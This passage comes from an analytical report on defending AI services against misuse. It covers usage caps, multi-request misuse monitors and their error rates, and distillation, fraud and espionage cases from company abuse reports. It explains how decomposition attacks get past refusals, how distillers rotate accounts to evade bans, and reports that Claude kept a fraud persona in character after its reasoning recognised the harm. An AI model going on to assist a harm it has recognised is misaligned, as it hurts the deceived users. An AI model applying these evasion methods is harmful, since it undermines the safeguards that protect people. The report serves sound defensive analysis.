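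When a few people account for much of the use, a cap can remove a lot of it while affecting hardly anyone else, so there was a sensible case for one at arXiv. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers.

Growth among other users can also outweigh the reduction from a cap. Suppose that in one month 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit ten, for a total of 1,260. A cap of two per person removes 160 papers, all from the 20 heaviest submitters, and leaves 1,100. If another 180 people then submit one paper each, the total rises to 1,280, more than before the cap, even though everyone complied with it. The same could happen to an AI company that caps its heaviest users while gaining many new light ones.

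Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, a record and about 4% more than in September. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so one month's total is not enough to conclude that it failed.

Monthly submissions to arXiv had grown by an average of about 2.9% a month over the previous two years. If that had continued, arXiv would have received about 41,500 papers in October, so the actual total was slightly above the trend. But if growth had recently sped up to 10% a month, there would have been about 44,400, and the cap would have prevented some 2,200. October may also be a busy month in general, since it set records in 2022 and 2023 too. arXiv's moderators already limited some heavy submitters at their own discretion, so the new rule may have changed less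 than it seems.

Some authors may also have got around the cap. It counts only the person who submits a paper, as telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, pointed out the day after the announcement, so large collaborations can have different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, says a paper mill, a business that produces papers in bulk, can also rotate its submitters. Avasthi expects the limit to instead restrict people such as a student posting several thesis chapters, or a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an honest author can lose half a month's allowance when one moderator rejects a paper.

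In the cost model, a willing co-author is a second account that costs almost nothing. arXiv has made new accounts harder to get. According to Gault, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author since January 2026; an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv also said it would impose one-year bans on people who submit low-quality AI-written papers. Neither measure does much to stop a paper mill that already has a dozen established authors.

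arXiv could measure the cap's effect by comparing how many papers each person submitted before and after October 1. A fall in the number of people submitting three or more would show only that the rule was in force. It would be more informative to count how many people submitted for the first time in months, and to check how often their papers shared authors with those of someone who had just reached the limit.

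## Experiments on detecting misuse across many requests

The chance that a company notices a harmful answer, *p*, was an input to the cost model. Researchers have since tested how well monitors, programs that read requests and flag suspicious ones, detect misuse. The results depend heavily on how much of a user's activity the monitor can read.

### Why one request may not be enough

In January 2025, a soldier set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. The soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Plenty of harmless people ask the same things. A monitor that checks only the words of a request can't distinguish between people who send the same words for different reasons.

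*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) discusses this case and another in which fraudsters used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. A request for one cover letter is normal, but requests from one account for forty letters, each for an applicant with a different name, would look odd unless the account belonged to a careers adviser. A user's history would probably help more in detecting the job fraud than the bombing, because a law-abiding gun owner might well ask all three of the soldier's questions in one afternoon.

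### A monitor that follows one user

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark (first called *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) to measure how much a history of requests helps detect misuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. The benchmark also has 15 on cybersecurity.

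Refusals alone were a poor safeguard. GPT-5 got about 1% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak model got about 51% right by sending GPT-5 a series of smaller, harmless-looking questions and combining the answers.

The researchers then tested whether Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, could pick out these smaller questions one at a time. They compared these with similar questions derived from the original test, which leading models normally answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples from the benchmark.

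The monitor with a history works in two stages. It first scores each request separately and keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones. A language model then reads those together and classifies the user as harmful or not. The service refuses later requests from users classified as harmful. In tests with histories of 10 to 400 requests, this method raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard. The larger model was probably better at recognizing how the requests were related. Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better.

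When the researchers set the monitor to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13–19% of its flags were correct. (The paper calls the other 81–87% a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless cases that a detector flags.) But when one request in 400 was harmful, 18% of flags from the monitor with a history were correct, compared with 0.4% for a monitor that scored requests separately.

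### How much history to read

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between users and AI agents. In the main test of split-up tasks, 582 conversations contained a harmful project spread over 3 to 13 requests, and 583 contained harmless projects. The researchers let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor based on Google's Gemma 4 caught 78% of the harmful projects when it read only the agent's latest message and 96% when it read the whole conversation so far.

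The monitors were much worse at identifying *when* a conversation became harmful. The researchers counted a monitor as successful only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the project. The monitor that caught 96% did this in 17% of the harmful conversations, and the best set-up did it in 50%. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Early flags are a serious fault if the monitor cuts off conversations automatically, but they matter less if a flag only prompts a reviewer to look at the account.

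On most of the models tested, the monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. A company that tracks misuse by account may still find them useful, since a user who keeps making dangerous requests is worth watching even if the model refuses every time.

This benchmark tests memory within a single conversation, but a company with usage records can compare all the conversations on an account. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this kind of comparison on a small set of 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 14 harmless cases chosen to look suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the cases every time, and only the text it was given changed.

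| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 14 | 9 |
| The full log of all sessions | 13 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 19 | 3 |

Reading everything was no better than reading one session at a time. Reading a selection of messages worked best, which fits Brown and colleagues' decision to keep only the most suspicious requests. But with so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference between 14 and 19. The attacks had also been rewritten to get past the monitor that read sessions separately, which made the test harder for that monitor. Azarafrooz works for the company Intrinsec AI and presents the test as a first look that can't establish detection rates for real traffic.

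### Linking requests across accounts

Per-account records don't help much if one project is spread over many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then groups the request with earlier ones on similar subjects, whoever sent them. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the main examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of requests skip that last step, so most users would notice no delay.

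The researchers hid cybersecurity exercises, which stood in for real attacks, among harmless conversations from public data sets. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% and the monitor 55%, at an error rate of 1.5%. The system's advantage shrinks when the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large.

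Linking accounts seems to matter most for detecting distillation, which needs many requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors on simple distillation campaigns that used many accounts. Monitors that compared accounts caught the campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, while monitors that checked each account separately caught essentially none. Every detector in the study did much worse against another kind of campaign, and two caught almost none of it. The successful monitors also detect innocent coordination, such as a customer testing a model from ten accounts, which looks just like distillation.

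*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds requests serving the same harmful purpose from their content alone, without using identities. On the researchers' own data, it caught more than 76% of harmful projects with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version more strictly, and it stopped nothing at settings chosen to keep wrongful blocking low. The paper's general result is that when a service can't link the identities behind requests, monitoring the requests alone can't keep both successful misuse and wrongful blocking low.

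Linking accounts is therefore useful for safety in itself, and so is making each new identity expensive. In the cost model, expensive accounts raised the attacker's costs. They should also make monitors work better, because an attacker who can afford only a few accounts leaves more requests in each account's history. An identity check could help in this way even if the company never reported anyone to the police.

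### When almost everyone is innocent

If misuse is rare enough, most of the users flagged by even an accurate detector will be innocent. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are trying to do serious harm, and a detector flags 90% of those 1,000 and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 bad actors and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share *b* of users are bad actors, and the detector catches a share *r* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are right is

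*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.00001. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, assumes that about 8% of requests are malicious. If 8% of users were bad actors, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. Serious misuse is presumably much rarer than 8%.

The next table changes only the false-positive rate. The detector still catches 900 of the 1,000 bad actors.

| Innocent users flagged | Number of false flags | Share of flags that are right |
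|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 0.009% |
| 2% | 2 million | 0.045% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 47% |

Most of the experiments above had false-positive rates between about 1.5% and 10%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages when allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless transcripts. These rates are per conversation or transcript, and each user may have many. If a monitor wrongly flags 2.7% of conversations, and its errors are independent, someone with 20 harmless conversations has a 42% chance of at least one false flag.

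False alarms probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as biologists and security researchers. In Azarafrooz's test, the two monitors that used information from several sessions raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary harmless cases, but several on 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks.

Automatic bans would be a bad use of the detector in the worked example. The company would close about 100,000 innocent users' accounts to remove 900 bad actors, some of whom would come back with new accounts. It would also miss another 100 bad actors.

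Human review is more practical. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 16,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. A large AI company could afford that, though it would need about 120 reviewers if the detector produced as many new flags every month. The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags, the company would ban 5,000 innocent people, more than five times the number of bad actors it could catch. And since more than 99% of flags are false, a tired reviewer could easily start dismissing all of them.

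The detector is still useful for deciding which users to investigate. A random user has a one in 100,000 chance of being a bad actor, while a flagged user has a one in 112 chance. That could justify a lower quota or an identity check, which would inconvenience an innocent user but be much easier to put right than a ban.

The company could also run a second, more expensive check on the flagged users. If that check kept 90% of the bad actors and cleared 99% of the innocent people, reviewers would receive 810 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. But the second check would have to make different mistakes from the first, and another model that read the same messages might well flag the same innocent users, such as security researchers.

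### From test data to real traffic

Laboratory tests can show that one monitor does better than another on the same data, but not how many of a company's users are bad actors, which strongly affects the share of flags that are correct. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used at most a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the worked example has about 100,000 innocent users for each bad actor.

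Test conversations may also be easier to sort than real ones. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a single Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated every tool. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), researchers usually test detectors of distillation on accounts that are entirely innocent or entirely devoted to copying the model. A real account may mix the two, especially if several people share it. Real attackers can also change their behaviour after a ban, which a fixed benchmark doesn't capture. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would work against someone trying to defeat it.

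A company could learn more by running a monitor on real traffic without acting on its flags. Reviewers could check a random sample of the flags to estimate how many are right. Estimating how many bad actors the monitor misses would be much harder. In the worked example, reviewers would have to examine about a million unflagged users to find one bad actor. The company could instead have testers attempt misuse from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many of those accounts the monitor catches, though that would measure only the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

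## What AI companies' abuse reports show

AI companies' abuse reports give some evidence of how misuse works in practice and what happens after a ban. They cover only the operations the companies caught, so they can't show what share of misuse goes undetected. Most of the figures relevant to quotas come from distillation cases, because distillation takes so many requests.

### How distillation works

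A developer sends a large set of tasks to one model, which researchers call the teacher, then saves its answers and trains a second model, the student, to answer in the same way. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor secretly does it with their models.

A developer can also use another model to grade the answers of the model it is training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

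Distillers especially want the teacher's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for training on summaries of the traces. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI experiment on cybersecurity tests, in which students trained on the exact traces also generally did better. After some further reinforcement learning, those students kept their lead when the models could use a lot of computing, but fell slightly behind when the models could use only a little.

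AI companies' main safety argument against copying their models is that the copy gains the skills without the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September 2026, adds that a model trained on copied exchanges can pick up dangerous biological or cyber skills even if those exchanges contain little about those subjects. The companies would object to being copied even if it posed no safety risk.

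Opinions differ on how much distillation helps the copier. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit is very uneven. A lab can catch up quickly in a skill it doesn't have its own process for training, but most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data.

### The campaigns reported in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

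The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average of 670. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts and averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each. At the other extreme, one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details recorded alongside each request and, in some cases, information from other firms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in matching patterns. Anthropic traced some of the recorded details to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It therefore relied mostly on usage records and linkage, as the laboratory tests would suggest. Its sign-up checks evidently hadn't stopped people from opening thousands of accounts, and it has since strengthened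 its verification of startups, educational accounts and security research programmes.

A company that trains large AI models could probably afford the 16 million answers and the 24,000 accounts used to collect them. At three cents each, the price of an ordinary answer from Claude Fable 5.2, the answers would have cost about $480,000. The real bill may have been much higher because coding tasks run longer, though the distillers may not have paid it. If each account had cost $100, that would have added $2.4 million, or 15 cents per answer.

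### What a cap of ten requests a day would have done

If Anthropic had limited every account to ten requests a day, the 24,000 accounts could have had at most 240,000 exchanges a day, and 16 million would have taken about 67 days. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so they may have taken longer than that even without a limit. The distillers could also have opened more accounts, and with about 53,000 they could have finished in 30 days.

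The cap of ten requests a day would have been much harder on ordinary users than on the distillers. Somebody planning a holiday can easily send ten messages in one sitting. The customer in OpenAI's sample usage record sent 470 requests in six and a half hours, which would take 47 days under the cap. Anthropic's Start tier currently allows 4,000 requests a minute, which over a day is 576,000 times the cap. A cap this low would essentially end the API business and delay the distillers by two months at most.

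A cap that applied only to new accounts would do less damage, because established customers wouldn't notice it. If it lasted for an account's first 30 days, a new business would have to wait a month before it could launch a product. The distillers could have collected 7.2 million exchanges in that time, a little under half of what they took. Anthropic's Evaluation tier works on the same principle, presumably with far higher limits.

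### Seven laboratories by September

Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It gives totals for five of them: over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba, 23 million for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and 400,000 for Xiaomi. Together that is about 190 million, or 12 times the February figure. Distillation probably grew, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it. The totals also cover different periods, from two weeks to three months.

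The report gives enough detail about four of the campaigns to work out how heavily each account was used and what effect the same cap would have had.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Actual days | Exchanges per account per day | Days needed at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | About 860 | 86 |
| Zhipu, processing reasoning traces | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | About 280 | 282 |
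| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | About 13 | 27 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | About 6 | 6 |

The cap would have severely limited Zhipu's campaign unless Zhipu found thousands more accounts, but on these averages it wouldn't have affected Moonshot's. Moonshot was passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as its own model's. The requests were spread over 5,380 accounts and looked like light use by many people, so even a quota strict enough to annoy nearly every honest customer wouldn't have stopped them.

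SenseTime bought some of its data from vendors that sold transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. A quota on SenseTime's accounts would have no effect on data collected this way.

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. It seems to have kept spare accounts ready, like the well-prepared attacker in the cost model. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

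Zhipu's case is unusually direct evidence of displacement. Its researchers first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model. According to Anthropic, they chose these models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Fable's refusal to give useful answers drove them away, and no quota or identity check would have had that effect.

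All of these counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject beyond protecting its models. It supports US export controls on advanced chips, and argued in February that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for them. OpenAI has also asked Congress for tighter controls. Anthropic's interest is no reason to think it made up the counts, but a company that wanted to minimise the problem might have counted differently.

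### What US agencies advise

The US government has publicly backed the accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies copying US models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory is only partly independent confirmation, since the agencies presumably relied on the US companies for much of their data. It also contains at least one mistake. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025.

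The agencies recommend three immediate actions for AI companies: looking for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers, and sharing information with each other and with cloud providers. These actions do not include lower quotas or identity checks.

Quotas are still relevant to the first recommendation. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price. A quota can help flag this behaviour even if it is too high to slow anyone down much. A legitimate startup might also reach the quota on its launch day, so a company would need other evidence before banning an account.

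Deliberately giving worse answers is risky for innocent customers, who may never find out and may build a product on those answers. A customer who is banned by mistake at least knows about it and can appeal.

### OpenAI's campaigns and mass bans

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt, which began in early July, to extract protected reasoning from the company's models. The operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning in conversation, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption, so OpenAI had to change how its models respond as well as ban accounts.

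A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes an approach combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's summary, OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, and closes whole networks at once. Closing networks should raise a distiller's costs considerably, as it did in the cost model. But new accounts must still be fairly easy to get if a company can ban tens of thousands in one week and find thousands more the next.

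Around November 2, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The limit applies to accounts rather than requests and requires no identity documents. Six days later, many users complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Some had resold or shared access, while others said they had used their accounts only for themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans when the article appeared, so the suggested link to distillation was a guess.

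OpenAI also tested its new protections by having six AI models try to extract protected reasoning. They succeeded in extracting reasoning from earlier in a conversation 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Such a fall could make quotas much more useful. At a 54% success rate, a distiller needs about two attempts per trace. At 0.2%, it needs about 500, so a quota of 1,000 requests a day allows two traces instead of 540. If each attempt costs three cents, the price of a trace rises from about 6 cents to $15. All those failures would also stand out in a usage record. (This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A distiller who finds one method that works can repeat it until OpenAI notices.)

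### The 90 to 99% fall

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that, in real traffic, new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The company called this "early evidence".

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That count leaves out final answers, which a distiller can also use for training.

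Anthropic describes three layers of defence against attempts to extract its models' reasoning. The first restricts access to the reasoning. For example, older Claude models can't read the traces of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning. The second is a classifier that blocks extraction attempts. The third tightens usage limits for accounts that keep trying and charges for requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

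The reported range covers the combined effect, with no separate figure for bans or tighter limits. The first two layers probably account for most of the fall. They directly protect the reasoning tokens that Anthropic counted, and Reuters links the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had also been banning distillers' accounts since at least February, but the volume of distillation it detected had still risen by July.

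Identity checks probably made some difference too. Anthropic can require a check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This targets resellers without bothering most honest customers. But Anthropic hasn't tested the checks separately from its other measures, so the size of their effect is unknown.

The measured fall also covers only data taken by distillers that Anthropic has detected. If some of them moved to methods it doesn't recognise, the measured amount would fall even if they took as much as before. I expect this explains at most a small part of the 99% fall, but it could explain more.

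Distillers who can't see a model's full reasoning can still train on summaries of it. In Anthropic's experiment, a student model trained on summaries scored 71.8%, compared with 80.4% for one trained on the full reasoning traces. How much protection hiding the traces provides depends on the student's score before distillation. If that score were 60%, for example, training on summaries would give more than half the gain of training on full traces.

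These defences cost Anthropic money, since distillers are often paying customers. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid use. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens costs $8 million as input or $40 million as output, though much of this traffic was probably for cheaper models. Honest customers also lose a little money because the classifier wrongly blocks some requests. The rate is below 0.1%, so a developer who sends 10,000 requests might have up to ten blocked and still be charged for them.

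Distillers may now be moving to Google. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarises a report by The Information, based on two unnamed people, that Google has become the main target and is banning suspicious accounts. That would fit with distillers being pushed out of Anthropic and OpenAI, but distillers also move to the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

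### Fraud that looks like an ordinary product

Some fraud also requires many requests. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas, or roughly 94 for each person they talked to.

If each account had been limited to ten requests a day, the studio would have needed about 17,000 accounts. With a more reasonable quota it would have needed far fewer, and it already had what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway organisations, mostly connected to resellers.

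The harm was hard to detect from the messages. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or roleplay app, and no single exchange showed that users believed they were talking to a human. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, however, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

An identity check that tied the throwaway organisations to one studio would have let Anthropic close them all at once. It wouldn't have revealed the fraud, because companion apps are a legal business. Somebody had to compare what Claude was doing with what the apps' users were told to find the fraud.

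### Extortion and espionage

Attackers can carry out a serious break-in with only a few accounts. Anthropic describes several operators it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private. One of them used a single stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

An identity check on the key's owner would not have helped, because the owner was a genuine company. A quota might have limited the damage, but only if it was set close to the company's normal use. The usage record could have helped the owner more, because three weeks of someone else's requests should be noticeable to anyone who checks the totals.

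Before Anthropic stopped them, the operators took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also broke into a software company and, through it, reached about 200 of its customers. In one case, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. An AI company that took even a day to review a flag would have been too late to prevent that theft, though it could still have prevented the next one.

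Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. A Russian-speaking espionage operation in the September 2026 report targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

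A state can supply its spies with genuine documents, so an identity check would probably have done little more than delay these groups. A tight quota could have slowed the Russian operation, which relied on AI agents for much of the routine work, but it could also have slowed honest programmers who run agents all day. The usage records were more useful because they showed whom the spies were targeting. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

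It's hard to tell how much of this harm Claude caused. Both groups might have broken into many of the same organisations without it, only more slowly. Anthropic tries to estimate the difference in speed, scale and depth, but it can't compare these groups with similar spies who had no access to AI. Nobody knows how much harm the bans prevented either, since a banned group may continue with another model.

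### Influence operations

Influence operations often need little output from a model. Claims Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI found a small set of accounts, probably from China, that wrote emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI also banned one ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. A single request can produce twenty short comments or a good email, so a quota that allows normal use would hardly affect these operations.

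The posts' effect depends mostly on what happens to them outside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The number of accounts or requests is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

OpenAI sometimes links accounts through evidence outside its own service. In a case study of an operation it calls "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how X accounts from another suspected operation shared a post written with one ChatGPT account. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. A usage record alone would have shown only that someone had asked for a post about US intelligence agencies.

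An identity check might deter some of these users, particularly those in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer its services, because a genuine local document would reveal their location. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had promoted a think tank with research falsely attributed to real academics. OpenAI said the users had evaded its regional restrictions. A check on where an account's owner lives would have made that harder, but an operation with a modest budget could probably pay someone in a permitted country to pass it.

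### Biology research and a ban that lasted days

The best case for identity checks comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. Such work can help with vaccines, but this project was due to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

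The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. It also began sending questions that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. The virus research continued, with editorial help from Claude.

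In another case, a reseller's customer spent about an hour using Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A cap on the whole account could have cut that total sharply and still left enough messages to draft one grant application. The classifier didn't block the work either, because the research had legitimate uses and aimed to weaken the virus.

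Cases like these are a small part of what hostile states' institutions do with Claude. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to such institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is one of the few figures in the reports that cover both worrying and harmless use, but it includes only users whom Anthropic had linked to those institutions.

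Anthropic concludes that it can't use a classifier to judge intent in this kind of research, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users whose records it can keep. The cases support this fairly well. The same request could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, so Anthropic needs to know which institution is asking. But if the account belongs to a reseller, checking the account holder wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic would also need to know whom the reseller serves.

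## What a fake, rented or stolen account costs

In the cost model, whether a ban was a minor expense or a serious obstacle depended on *c*, the cost of another account. The most detailed price data comes from social media, where spammers were already buying fake accounts by the thousand in 2012.

### The price of a phone number

Many websites text a code to each new user's phone, since most people have only one or two numbers. Vendors undermine this check by selling the use of a phone number for a single sign-up. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of these vendors' prices, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI).

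According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors and chose five of the busiest that publish both their prices and their stock. A program collects these figures for each combination of country and platform, and the researchers average the prices, giving more weight to those with more stock. The index covers more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI.

In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

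Prices also vary by platform, from 8 cents for Shopify and 10 cents for X to 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass for one from another country.

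AI accounts are more like Facebook accounts, because other users don't see the phone number. A buyer can use a number from the cheapest country that the company accepts. If it accepts both British and Japanese numbers, the buyer needs to pay only 10 cents.

A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another, largely because platforms block many virtual phone numbers. If every attempt cost 26 cents, a success would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and less than 30 cents from the second. A buyer may have other expenses, such as email addresses. Still, the cost model's figure of $1 per account looks about right for a service that checks only a phone number.

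### What happened when Twitter and Google tightened their checks

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). The median price was 4 cents per account, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day.

Even weak checks raised the price somewhat. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents each without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it, although the researchers couldn't test whether they worked.

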